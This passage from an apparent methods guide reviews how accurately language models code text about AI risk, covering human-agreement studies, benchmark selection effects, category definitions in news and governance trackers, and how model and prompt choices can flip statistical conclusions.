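A better test would have both the model and a new group of people try to reproduce the original labels. Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026) did this with messages that participants wrote in experiments for three published articles. The model's labels differed from those of research assistants no more than the assistants' labels differed from the original ones. But in some cases the model agreed poorly with the assistants or failed to reproduce the original statistical results.

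Progress in AI probably explains less of the gap than one might expect. The newest models that Nakamura and colleagues used came out after Yang's study, but even Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from July 2024, fell within the ranges that Nakamura and colleagues reported. Model size seems to matter somewhat in both projects. According to the notes on Yang's paper, models with at least 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) produced more reliable labels.

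Yang found that when models agreed more with each other on a task, they also agreed more with the original labels, and the other study is consistent with this. Before paying people to code a new category, a researcher can therefore run several models on it and treat disagreement among them as a sign that their labels may be unreliable. Models that agree may still all be making the same mistake.

Both results can be right, because a model may apply a written codebook about as well as a new human coder would and still fail to reproduce an old dataset. If a tracker that began with human coders switches to a model in 2026, part of the measured change between 2025 and 2026 may come from the switch, even if the model codes well. Yang also reports that substituting model labels often changed the original studies' conclusions.

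### Easy texts and untrained students

Models score highest on texts with clear answers. In Haman's ContentBench, a public test, models sort 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research into five categories: praise, criticism, sarcasm, questions and procedural remarks. Of the 59 models Haman tested, the best low-cost ones matched the reference label 97% to 99% of the time. Several of these could code 50,000 posts for a few dollars.

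The reference labels came from three other models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, and the first two had also written the posts. A post entered the test only if all three gave it the same label, and Haman then checked the results. Haman acknowledges that this procedure removes the kind of text on which models and people tend to disagree.

Nakamura and colleagues' results suggest how much that selection matters. In the two studies with specialists, models matched the three doctoral students on 96% of the texts where the models agreed most with each other, but on only 58% of the texts where they agreed least. A model could therefore score 98% on ContentBench and still get mediocre results on a random sample of news.

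ContentBench is better at exposing models that get even the clear cases wrong. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that researchers can run on their own computers, gave the reference label for only 4% of the hard sarcastic posts. A researcher who uses such a model to track opinions about AI on social media may count a sarcastic post about killer robots as a sincere warning.

Bermejo and colleagues used real news, which is closer to what a tracker of AI coverage would code. Their 210 Spanish articles covered a government programme that paid off towns' debts to their suppliers. Four models and 146 university students had to list the towns in each article, count them, and say whether the article criticised the local government. If it did, they also had to identify who was criticising whom. This last task can be hard because a reader may need to know that a named politician belongs to the opposition.

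To create the reference labels, one researcher coded every article and a second person reviewed it. Other team members settled disagreements. The two readers agreed on whether an article contained criticism 91% of the time. Where there was criticism, they agreed on its source about 73% of the time and on its target about 73% of the time. These figures may be somewhat inflated because the reviewer received the first reader's answers along with the article.

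All four models came closer to these labels than the students did, although GPT-3.5's lead was not always statistically significant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, did best. The more advanced models generally did better on difficult articles than the students did on easy ones. They also did better than the better-performing half of the students.

The students did significantly better than chance on every task. But each read only three articles, for course credit and without training, and two students who read the same article gave the same answer about criticism only 58% of the time. A professional coder who had practised on 50 articles would be harder for a model to beat. On the three tasks where everyone had the same instructions, the best models matched the reference labels at least 70% of the time, but somewhat less often than the researchers' two readers had matched each other. The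 2024 models therefore fell between untrained students and careful specialists.

### Why averages can be better than single labels

*Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2025) reports figures that look far better than most of the alphas above. The paper measures political parties' positions on six issues, including immigration, the economy and the environment, using 235 manifestos in 21 languages.

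GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each summarised what a manifesto said about an issue. Each model then scored all three summaries from 1 to 7, or gave no score if a summary contained no clear position. This produced up to nine scores. The researchers repeated the scoring with a few worked examples in the prompt, then averaged the scores from both rounds, up to 18 in total.

Benoit and colleagues compared the models' scores with surveys in which specialists on each country rate its parties, typically 12 to 16 per party. For most issues, the correlation between the models' averages and the specialists' was between 0.87 and 0.92. (A correlation of 1 means that one set of scores rises exactly in line with the other.) This is about as high as it could reasonably go, because when the researchers repeatedly split the specialists into two random groups, the groups' averages typically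 correlated at around 0.90.

The study did not test how accurately the models label individual passages. A correlation between averages can be high for other reasons, so it does not show that the models label passages with 90% accuracy.

One is that random errors cancel out. If the error in a single score has a standard deviation (a measure of typical size) of σ, and the errors in any two scores correlate at ρ, then the average of n scores has an error of

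σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If each score's error has a standard deviation of 1 point and the errors are independent, averaging 18 scores reduces the standard deviation to 0.24 points. If the errors correlate at 0.5, it falls only to 0.73, and averaging a thousand more scores would barely reduce it further. Models that learned from similar text probably share some of their errors, which limits the benefit of adding more models.

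Another reason is that parties differ a lot. Say their true positions have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the averaged scores still have an error of 0.73. If the errors are unrelated to the positions, the scores will correlate with the truth at

√(1.5² / (1.5² + 0.73²)) = 0.90

An error of that size rarely makes a far-left party look like a far-right one. But if the true positions vary by only 0.5 points, the same error reduces the correlation to 0.57.

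Benoit and colleagues had a similar problem with decentralisation, the one issue on which their correlation was clearly lower. Nearly all the manifestos favoured it, so there was little variation to detect. The specialists, who could use everything they knew about a party, still spread the parties across the whole scale.

This also counts against the suspicion that the models were simply repeating memorised survey results, since they should then have done well on decentralisation too. The researchers also removed party names from the summaries and had GPT-4o score them again, and the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99. However, this tests only the scoring. The models wrote the summaries from the full manifestos, and GPT-4o sometimes inferred a missing position from the party's general ideology.

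Averaging does not correct every kind of error. Political scientists have long estimated party positions by having people label each sentence of a manifesto and counting the labels. Benoit and colleagues cite an experiment in which the reliability of trained coders on this task was typically between 0.3 and 0.5. Although each manifesto contains many sentences, estimates based on such labels correlated much less well with the specialists' ratings than the models' scores did.

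For someone publishing shares, the biggest limitation of correlation is that a constant shift doesn't affect it. If a model scored every party one point too high, the correlation would not change. Benoit and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of scores and found a close match on four of the six issues.

A tracker of AI risk can go wrong in the same way. The share of articles that a model marks yes is

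recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

If a model has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 3%, a newspaper that discusses existential risk in 2% of its AI articles will appear to do so in 4.5%. For newspapers with true shares of 4% and 6%, the reported shares will be 6.1% and 7.6%. The ranking is correct, and the correlation between the reported and true shares is 1. Yet the first newspaper's reported share is more than double its true share, and the third appears to cover the subject 1.7 times as often as the first when it actually covers it three times as often. If the model's error rates also differ between newspapers, even the ranking may be wrong.

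## How the definition of AI risk affects accuracy

A model can code one category well and another badly, so its accuracy depends partly on how researchers define and divide the risks. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify AI risks reported in the news in two studies. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which covers news outlets in 27 countries, reports a macro-F1 of 0.60 against human labels. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, which covers six countries, reports 0.90. The studies differed most obviously in their lists of categories, but they also differed in other ways.

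### From articles to summaries to labels

In neither study did GPT-4o assign a risk category to a whole article. The work went in four steps:

1. The researchers searched GDELT, an archive of online news, for about 40 AI terms, kept the links from established news outlets and downloaded whatever text they could.
2. GPT-4o answered yes or no to whether each article described at least one impact of an AI system, good or bad.
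3. GPT-4o listed the negative impacts in each remaining article, in one sentence each.
4. GPT-4o assigned each of those sentences to a single category.

| What remained | 27 countries | 6 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Links found | 1,218,058 | 921,057 |
| Links from listed news outlets | 235,636 | 178,172 |
| Articles with full text | 42,853 | 31,252 |
| Articles with any impact, according to GPT-4o | 32,439 | 20,935 |
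| Articles with a negative impact | 16,312 | 12,385 |
| One-sentence summaries of negative impacts | 47,731 | 36,793 |
| Summaries that people also coded | 1,060 | 300 |

The human coders labelled the summaries, not the articles, so the scores of 0.60 and 0.90 describe only the fourth step. The researchers checked the earlier steps separately. On 300 articles, GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers had a macro-F1 of 0.82. For the six-country study, they also compared the summaries of 50 articles with the originals and found them sound for 48. For one of the other two articles, GPT-4o had overlooked the negative impacts, and for the other it had listed a harm with no direct link to an AI system.

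Losses compound across the steps. If the filter kept 90% of the articles about extinction, the summaries mentioned extinction for 90% of those, and the classifier recognised 95% of those summaries, the whole process would find 77% of the articles, though a reader who saw only the classifier's score would expect 95%.

The filter may be especially likely to exclude articles about extinction because of how its prompt defines an impact. The prompt describes an impact as an effect, consequence or outcome of an AI system that "positively or negatively affects" people or society. The later prompts include harms that "may" affect people, but the filter's definition does not. GPT-4o could reasonably answer no for a column about a superintelligence that nobody has built, and the column would then never reach the step with a category for existential risk.

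Filtering the articles first also changes the denominator of the published percentages. Allaham and colleagues report existential risk in 7.2% of the articles in which GPT-4o had already found a negative impact. That would be about 2.8% of all 42,853 AI articles with full text.

### Thirty-one categories

The researchers in the 27-country study began with a list of risks that other scholars had drawn from government and company policies. The list had no category for human extinction. Two of the researchers coded 1,060 summaries and added 16 categories for impacts that did not fit the list, including existential risk, environmental risk and "humanness" (the loss of human qualities such as creativity). The final list had 31 categories, including "no impact" for sentences that described no negative consequence.

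The two coders reached an alpha of 0.97, far higher than human coders reached in most of the studies described earlier. But they created many of the categories while coding and kept revising the definitions, so they probably developed a shared sense of the boundary between "ethical risks" and "structure and power risks" that a newcomer would lack. GPT-4o had only a sentence or so on each category. A third person working from the same short definitions would have made a fairer comparison, and might well have scored below 0.97.

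Many of the definitions also overlap. If a lawyer files a brief citing court cases that a chatbot made up, this could be an information risk (fabricated content), a performance risk (a malfunction) or an operational misuse (unreliable legal advice), but GPT-4o had to choose one.

Before scoring the model, the researchers merged the 30 risk categories into 12 broader ones, so some mistakes no longer count as errors. For example, a fake video of a candidate could be coded as deception or as political misuse, but both are "societal risks" after merging. The lawyer's brief can still be miscoded, because information risks stayed separate while performance and operational misuse both went into "system and operational risks".

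The table gives the results for nine of the merged categories. The last column is an estimate of how many summaries GPT-4o put in each. Correct labels equal recall times the human count, and also precision times the model's count, so

model's count = human count × recall / precision

| Category | Human count | Precision | Recall | Model's count, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 18 |
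| Existential | 38 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 48 |
| Societal | 299 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 355 |
| Legal and rights-related | 170 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 195 |
| Cognitive | 57 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 68 |
| Content safety | 37 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 45 |
| System and operational | 129 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 117 |
| Structure and power | 22 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 14 |
| No impact | 97 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 6 |

Existential risk was one of the easier categories, with an F1 of 0.84. GPT-4o found 36 of the 38 cases and wrongly put about 12 others in the category. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.83 to 0.99 for recall and from 0.61 to 0.85 for precision. The task was also easier than coding news articles, because a one-sentence summary that mentions human extinction is hard to misread, while an article may mention it only in the twentieth paragraph.

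Because the overall score was low, the researchers published results only for the six categories with a recall of at least 0.70, the first six in the table. This threshold excludes categories that the model often misses, but not those it assigns too often. GPT-4o assigned five of the six too often, existential risk by about a quarter. A category with precision and recall both at 0.65 would give a more accurate published share than one with precision of 0.58 and recall of 0.70, because its false positives and false negatives would cancel out.

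GPT-4o did worst on "no impact". The human coders judged that 97 of the 1,060 sentences described no negative consequence. GPT-4o recognised about five of these and gave nearly all the others a risk label. The same seems to have happened in the full dataset, where 47,347 of the 47,731 summaries (more than 99%) are in the 12 risk categories. If the human sample is representative, about 9% of the summaries should have had no risk label.

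The model disagreed with the human coders on 36% of the merged labels, but when the researchers reviewed its work, they called only 14.6% of the labels plainly wrong. In many of the other disagreements, the model's label was a plausible alternative, as one would expect when definitions overlap. The researchers were judging their own categories, so another reader might count a different share of the labels as wrong.

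The prompt printed in the paper's appendix also contains a mistake. The definition beside "existential_threats" concerns unequal access to AI and is almost the same as the one for "ethical_impact". The intended definition, the extinction of humanity or the collapse of civilisation, is in a separate list. This may be only a copying error in the paper. But if GPT-4o received the prompt as printed, it found 36 of 38 cases by relying on the category's name instead of the definition, a tendency Halterman and Keith warned about. Relying on the name would have helped here, because the name means roughly what the researchers wanted, but it would hurt a project that used "existential" in an unusual sense.

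### Seven categories

For the six-country study, the researchers switched to the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines dozens of earlier lists of AI risks into seven domains. GPT-4o chose among the repository's subcategories, and the researchers merged its answers into the seven domains before scoring. GPT-4o's F1 score was lowest for human-computer interaction, at 0.76, and reached 1.00 for "AI system safety, failures and limitations".

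Broader categories probably explain much of the improvement, since they leave fewer ways to be wrong. But the comparison is not clean:

- The sample was smaller. A random 300 summaries might include only 20 or so about human-computer interaction, the least common domain.
- The articles came from fewer countries, though from the same archive and the same period.
- The researchers gave no figure for agreement between human coders.
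- The "no impact" category dragged down the earlier average. Without it, the macro-F1 of 0.60 would have been about 0.64, so this accounts for only a small part of the gap.

The appendix reproduces the old 32-option prompt, including its wrong definition of existential threats, instead of one based on the MIT categories, so readers cannot see which instructions produced the 0.90. Recoding the original 1,060 summaries into the seven domains would show how much of the improvement came from the change in categories.

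The higher score is also less useful for studying discourse about extinction than it looks, because the MIT domains have no separate category for existential risk. The closest fit is "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which includes AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones and AI with dangerous capabilities. But that domain also covers unreliable systems, systems whose decisions nobody can explain, and the welfare of AI systems. A text about a chatbot that gives bad medical advice and a text about a machine that kills everyone can therefore both correctly get the same label.

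In the six-country study, 20.1% of American articles with a negative impact fell into the system safety domain, while in the 27-country study, 6.7% of such articles from North America concerned existential risk. The samples differ, but a journalist who treated the first number as a measure of concern about extinction could overstate that concern about threefold.

Extinction can also fall under other domains, because MIT sorts risks mainly by how they arise, not by how bad they could get. If terrorists use AI to design a virus that wipes out humanity, the natural label is "malicious actors and misuse". If companies race to build a system they cannot control, the label may be "socioeconomic and environmental harms", which includes competitive dynamics. So even if all seven labels were applied perfectly, they would not show what share of articles are about extinction. The subcategories would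 help, but the researchers scored GPT-4o only on the domains.

### Ten incidents under five schemes

A test MIT ran for its AI incident tracker isolates the effect of definitions better, because the texts stayed the same. Two experts and eight models classified ten incidents under five schemes, including the severity of the harm and the risk level under the EU AI Act, which runs from minimal to unacceptable. The experts then resolved their disagreements, and the researchers compared the models' labels with the agreed ones.

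The researchers measured agreement on the two schemes with ordered levels using weighted kappa, which, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one level. The experts scored 0.56 with each other on the AI Act's levels and only 0.31 on severity.

Several models matched or beat the human baseline on severity without help. On the AI Act's levels, four of the eight models scored below zero, which is worse than chance. Across all models and prompts, errors on these levels did not lean strongly in one direction (43% were too high and 57% too low). The researchers attribute the errors to difficulty telling the levels apart.

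Better definitions fixed most of this. Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations for their ratings and proposed five clarifications. With all five in the prompt, its agreement with the experts matched or exceeded their agreement with each other under every scheme. Agreement also rose in the earlier experiment, when Nakamura and colleagues rewrote a codebook. However, MIT tested the clarifications on the ten incidents they were based on, so they may work less well on new ones. With only ten incidents, changing one label moves simple agreement by ten percentage points. Matching the experts on severity is also a low standard, since they barely agreed with each other.

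### When talk of governance counts as risk

Laws and policy documents are harder to code than news in one respect, because they are full of the vocabulary of risk even when they discuss no particular risk. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) reports how researchers at MIT and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents about AI governance. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to code more than 950 documents for their coverage of MIT's detailed list of risks. The paper presents this work as a pilot.

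The risk with the most coverage was "governance failure", meaning rules and oversight that are inadequate or cannot keep pace with AI. This might reflect a real worry among lawmakers, but MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model tends to find coverage where there is only governance-related language. A bill that sets up an AI oversight board will mention compliance, accountability and enforcement throughout, and a model could easily label it "governance failure" even if it never says that governance might fail. In a collection of governance documents, this bias would inflate the coverage recorded for that category.

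Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, give a rule meant to prevent over-attribution. A document covers a risk only if it addresses the risk itself, and a description of governance structures counts as governance failure only if it explains how they might fail or become ineffective. In the updated results, listed in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Subdomain*, security vulnerabilities rank first and governance failure second. This could reflect better coding, but the collection also grew to more than 1,000 documents, and the warning about over-attribution remains.

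The definition of coverage also affects the figures. Hung and colleagues rate coverage as none, minimal (a brief mention of no more than a few sentences) or good (a clear description of measures against the risk, typically a paragraph or more). For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the federal documents that mention it are rated good. For those risks, a tracker that counts every mention will report at least twice the share of documents that a tracker counting only good coverage would. According to learnbydoingwithsteven's summary of *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the pilot used a five-point scale, and the team switched to a three-point scale because it was more reliable.

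The map's accuracy is still unclear. CSET named the winning model in its account of the pilot but did not report how often the model's answers matched the reviewers'. The pilot covered only six documents, so even a high match rate would be weak evidence. In 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative described a systematic validation study as still ongoing and was relying on spot-checks. Until the initiative publishes error rates, the map is best used to identify large contrasts, such as the gap between security vulnerabilities and AI welfare, rather than to rank risks with similar scores.

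In a related project, *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) coded the public documents of 200 large companies against MIT's 24 risks. They counted a risk only if the company acknowledged that it exists or is relevant. A language model coded every passage that contained certain AI and risk keywords, and people then reviewed each company-risk classification.

Keeping the risks separate also reveals differences that a single figure for companies acknowledging any AI risk would hide. Among the general-purpose AI developers in the sample, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged the risk of misalignment, meaning AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones.

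### Abstract and tangible risks

Some projects divide AI risk by how people talk about it rather than by the kind of harm. *From Paperclips to Bombs* examines whether discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated AI, shifted between "abstract" and "tangible" risks after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The researchers first studied how people on the forum frame AI risk, then used computer-assisted classification to measure how far the balance between the framings had shifted. The distinction between abstract and tangible risk can be hard to apply. For example, a post about an AI that helps someone build a bioweapon describes a familiar kind of weapon, but the attack is hypothetical and could kill everyone. Whether the post counts as abstract or tangible depends on which of these features the codebook prioritizes.

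That choice can even reverse a trend. Suppose posts like this one make up 10% of a forum before ChatGPT and 20% afterwards, and the other posts always split evenly between the two framings. Tangible risk then rises from 55% to 60% of posts if the codebook counts the bioweapon posts as tangible, but falls from 45% to 40% if it counts them as abstract.

### Five confusions in one sentence

The same few mistakes recur across these projects, and a coder can make all of them when labelling a single sentence, such as "Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a 'hoax'." The sentence describes a remark by US President Donald Trump that the Associated Press reported in September 2026.

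The coder might confuse mention with endorsement. The sentence mentions extinction, but the reporter is neither warning about it nor agreeing with Trump. It would count under a rule that asks whether a text discusses existential risk, but not under Saeri and colleagues' rule about acknowledging a risk. Allaham and colleagues' process could lose this distinction before anyone assigned a category. If GPT-4o summarised the article as "AI could destroy humanity", the label "existential" would be correct for the summary, but the summary would give the model and the human coders no sign that the article was about someone dismissing the idea.

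Confusing topic with stance makes totals misleading. Suppose that in one month 60 articles warn of extinction and 40 dismiss the risk, and that the next month there are still 60 warnings but 90 dismissals. The number of articles on the topic has risen by half, which looks like growing alarm, but the share that warn of extinction has fallen from 60% to 40%.

Emotional tone is not a reliable measure of stance on AI risk. A program that scores tone would probably rate the sentence as strongly negative because "fears", "destroying" and "hoax" are all negative words, yet the person quoted is saying that there is nothing to fear. Conversely, a cheerful profile of an AI company's founder may mention in passing the founder's view that the technology has a 10% chance of killing everyone.

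The remark describes no actual harm, so it counts only if the codebook also covers possible harm. It would not qualify for the OECD's monitor, because it describes no harmful or hazardous event, but researchers surveying public debate would want to keep it. If the codebook refers only to "AI harms", the coder has to guess whether possible harm is included.

Finally, one label can cover several risks. "Destroying humanity" might refer to a rogue AI, an engineered virus or a nuclear war started by mistake, and these belong in different MIT domains. Because the sentence doesn't specify which, a coder who must choose one domain will have to assume a mechanism, and a model might pick "misinformation" because of the word "hoax". If the rest of the article also mentions job losses or surveillance, a coder limited to one label per article would have to drop all but one of these risks.

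A codebook can avoid most of this by asking separate questions.

| Question | Answer for the sentence about Trump |
|---|---|
| Does the text mention AI causing human extinction? | Yes |
| Who takes a position on it? | Trump |
| What is that position? | Rejects the risk |
| Does the writer take a position? | No |
| Has the harm happened, or is it only possible? | Only possible |
| Which mechanisms does the text name? | None |

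Separate questions give the coder more chances to make an error. If a model answers each of the six questions correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all six right for only 74% of texts. A tracker therefore needs questions only for the distinctions it will publish, and it needs to measure the error on each one. For example, a tracker that reports how many articles warn of extinction needs to measure how accurately the model identifies those warnings, not just how accurately it finds articles that mention extinction.

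## How prompts and model choice change the results

Two researchers can work from the same codebook and still publish different percentages, because a codebook leaves many practical choices open:

- Which model to use, and in what size. A commercial model may be more capable, but the company can retire it, as Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc warn in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024).
- How to word the question. "Does this article discuss extinction?" may catch a passing mention that "Is this article about extinction?" excludes.
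- What order to put the instructions and categories in. According to *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024), recent and repeated text in a prompt has the most effect on the output.
- Whether to include coded examples.
- Whether to ask for reasoning before the label.
- What temperature to set, which controls how much chance affects the output.
- Whether the output should be a word, a numeric code or a score.
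- What to do with refusals and answers that match no category.

Temperature divides the scores in the probability formula given earlier, which raises the odds between two answers to the power of 1/temperature. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so "no" appears in under 2% of runs. At temperature 0, the program always picks the more likely answer. Even then, labels for borderline texts can change between runs, because small variations in how the hardware does the arithmetic can change which answer scores higher.

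### How often the conclusion is wrong

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often reasonable choices of model and prompt lead to a wrong conclusion. They used 37 coding tasks from 21 published datasets, including stance on climate change and the ideology of party manifestos. Eighteen models, ranging from one-billion-parameter models to GPT-4o, coded the texts at temperature 0 with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

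They then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the kind a researcher might publish, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the share of texts in a category between two groups and checked whether the difference was statistically significant, meaning too large to put down to chance by the usual 5% standard. They ran every test with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, and counted a conclusion from model labels as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

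The table gives an invented example of each of the four types of error, with the actual error rates for the best and worst of the 18 models.

| Error | Example | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | Human labels show no difference between tabloids and broadsheets in how often they discuss extinction, but the model's labels do | 26% | 26% |
| Missed effect | Human labels show more warnings of extinction after ChatGPT's release, but the model's labels show no significant change | 32% | 59% |
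| Wrong sign | Human labels show columnists warning of extinction more often than reporters, but the model's labels show the reverse | 4% | 16% |
| Wrong size | Both sets of labels show a rise, but it is from 4% to 6% in the human labels and from 4% to 10% in the model's | off by 41% on average | off by 77% on average |

The false-positive rate covers only hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two rates cover only those for which they did. To get a single figure, Baumann and colleagues averaged the two groups. For GPT-4o this is

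(26.3% + 31.7% + 4.3%) / 2 = 31%

and for Llama 3.2-1B it is 50%. Labels assigned at random would score 53%, so the smallest models were hardly better than guessing. The risk also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on ideology and framing.

Accurate labels made correct conclusions more likely but did not guarantee them. In one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

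Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If a difference is barely significant with the human labels and just misses significance with the model's, it counts as a missed effect even though the two results are almost the same. Error rates approached 70% for hypotheses close to the 5% significance threshold but remained substantial far from it, so borderline cases can't explain all the errors. The researchers had also removed texts on which the human coders disagreed, which probably left texts that were easier for the models to label.

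### Why prompts can matter little on average and a lot in one study

Baumann and colleagues also looked for what predicts a wrong conclusion. The factors they examined together explained only 15% of the variation. Of that explained variation, including examples in the prompt accounted for 0.1%, and using a detailed prompt instead of a brief one accounted for 0.01%. Yet by choosing among the models and prompts they had tested, they could produce a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference. Where there was a real difference, they could hide it in 98% of cases and reverse it in 68%.

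Both findings can be true because the first concerns the average. For example, three prompts might be tested on ten hypotheses, with prompt A giving the wrong answer on hypotheses 1 to 3, prompt B on 4 to 6 and prompt C on 7 to 9. Each prompt is wrong 30% of the time, so the choice of prompt doesn't affect the average risk of a wrong answer. But someone who picks the prompt after seeing the results can get a wrong answer on nine of the ten hypotheses.

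The tiny percentages also leave out much of the effect a prompt can have. The analysis did not include paraphrasing as a factor, and it held accuracy constant, although a better prompt would help mainly by improving accuracy.

The 94% comes from varying the model as well as the prompt, so it does not isolate the effect of paraphrasing. The search covered every model with every prompt, at least 90 combinations per hypothesis, and some of those models were too weak for a careful researcher to use. With only the seven best models, the researchers could still produce a false positive for 70% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed and hide 68% of the real differences. Those rates are still alarming, because a reader who sees only the chosen combination cannot tell how many others the researcher tried.

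For about 30% of the hypotheses where there was no true difference, none of the 35 or more combinations of a good model and a prompt produced a false positive. If each combination had an independent 26% chance of error, at least one would almost certainly have produced a false positive. Running several combinations is therefore informative, because some conclusions hold across all of them. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the combinations in advance and reporting the results from every one.

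Even an honest researcher tracking public discourse about AI risk might try three prompts and keep the one whose trend looks most plausible, which biases the results towards what they already believed.

### Rewording the same question

Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, offer a way to check a prompt before anyone pays for human coding. Their software measures two things:

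1. It runs the same prompt on the same texts repeatedly, 30 times in their tests, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha as if each run were a different coder.
2. It has another program paraphrase the prompt, runs the paraphrases on the same texts, and calculates alpha as if each paraphrase were a different coder.

They suggest an alpha of 0.8 as a rough benchmark. In their main tests, which used GPT-3.5 on 12 tasks, most prompts gave stable labels when repeated. Labels were less stable when the prompts were paraphrased. Even with fairly close paraphrases, alpha fell below 0.8 or swung widely for stance towards Donald Trump, the tone of news articles and the issues that survey respondents considered most important.

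The prompt for news tone may have contributed to the problem, because it included an instruction to label each article "positive or negative" but then listed neutral as a third option. A paraphrase that gave more or less weight to the first instruction could easily have changed the labels. The newer GPT-4o mini was more stable on the news and stance tasks, but hardly better at guessing how someone voted from a short profile that omitted the person's party and ideology, information that no prompt wording could supply.

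The full set of tests cost about $158, and a 2% sample costing about $3 recovered the basic pattern for most datasets, so testing is cheap enough for any tracker. A high score shows that the labels are repeatable, but not that they are correct.

Accuracy can also depend heavily on the prompt's wording. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026) tested 20 prompts with the same meaning by having GPT-4o mini sort 500 questions by the type of answer they called for, such as a person, a place or a number. Accuracy ranged from 55% to 81%. The most accurate prompt told the model to examine the question's meaning and identify the type of answer, while the least accurate asked what kind of answer someone asking the question would expect. Labels varied much less when the task was to rate the truth of political claims.

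Liu found that taking the majority label from ten prompts cut the variation by 90% and raised average accuracy by about 9%. But it costs ten times as much and can't correct a mistake that most of the prompts produce. The two prompts Liu quotes list the six categories without defining them, so a codebook with definitions might have removed some of the variation more cheaply.

### Which choices matter most

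To compare the choices directly, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, varied them one at a time. Six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, coded four kinds of political text:

- how far speakers in EU Council debates approved of a proposal, from 1 to 5
- whether sentences from the European Parliament described environmental harm, and how close to home it was
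- whether news articles were positive or negative about the US economy
- which of eight topics a New Zealand parliamentary speech concerned

The researchers varied the model, its size, whether the prompt included examples, and the style of the prompt. The styles included persona prompting, which meant telling the model that it was an expert political scientist, and chain-of-thought prompting, which meant encouraging it to reason step by step. They took the definitions and examples from human codebooks and did not adjust them after seeing the results.

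Model choice mattered most. Average F1 scores differed by more than 0.15 between models, and a different model scored highest on each task. None of the usual advice consistently improved results. Larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones from the same family, and examples, personas and step-by-step reasoning helped in some cases and hurt in others. Step-by-step reasoning reduced DeepSeek R1's F1 on economic news from 0.71 to 0.47. McLaren and colleagues suggest that the model changed answers that were initially correct.

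The detailed results point to a different explanation, because accuracy in that test fell only from 73% to 72%. A smaller version of DeepSeek R1 shows the problem more clearly. It had an accuracy of 69% on the same news articles but an F1 of 0.07. With two categories that is impossible, since even a program that called every article negative would score about 0.38. Most likely, the scoring software treated each unusable answer, such as "mixed", as an extra category with an F1 of zero. If the two real categories each score 0.71, one stray category lowers the average to

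(0.71 + 0.71 + 0) / 3 = 0.47

which is the figure reported.

McLaren and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa for each task. Kappa is another measure of agreement corrected for chance, and a few stray answers have little effect on it. The table shows each measure averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | F1 | Kappa | Kappa with examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
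| Qwen 3 32B | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The six models are much closer together on kappa than on F1, and DeepSeek R1 moves from fourth place to first. Model size also seems to predict kappa better than it predicts F1. DeepSeek R1's average kappa rises with every step in size, from 0.09 for the smallest version to 0.43 for the largest, whereas its average F1 drops from 0.40 at 8 billion parameters to 0.18 at 14 billion, then rises to 0.43 at 70 billion. The kappa pattern fits Baumann and colleagues' finding that larger models led to fewer wrong conclusions, with diminishing returns.

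The kappa results still give reason to doubt prompting advice. Adding examples to the prompt never raised a model's average kappa by more than 0.01, and for three of the six models it lowered kappa by about 0.03 to 0.05. Personas changed it by less than 0.02 in either direction, and step-by-step reasoning by between −0.02 and +0.04. Each condition ran only once, so differences this small may be due to chance. McLaren and colleagues mainly recommend testing the options on one's own task against human labels, and that advice doesn't depend on which measure is right.

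### Refusals and unusable answers

A researcher can drop a model's unusable answers, count them as errors, assign them to a default category or run the model again, and this choice can change the published result. For example, in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) had three 2023 models code texts with up to 16 prompts per task and calculated accuracy from the usable answers only.

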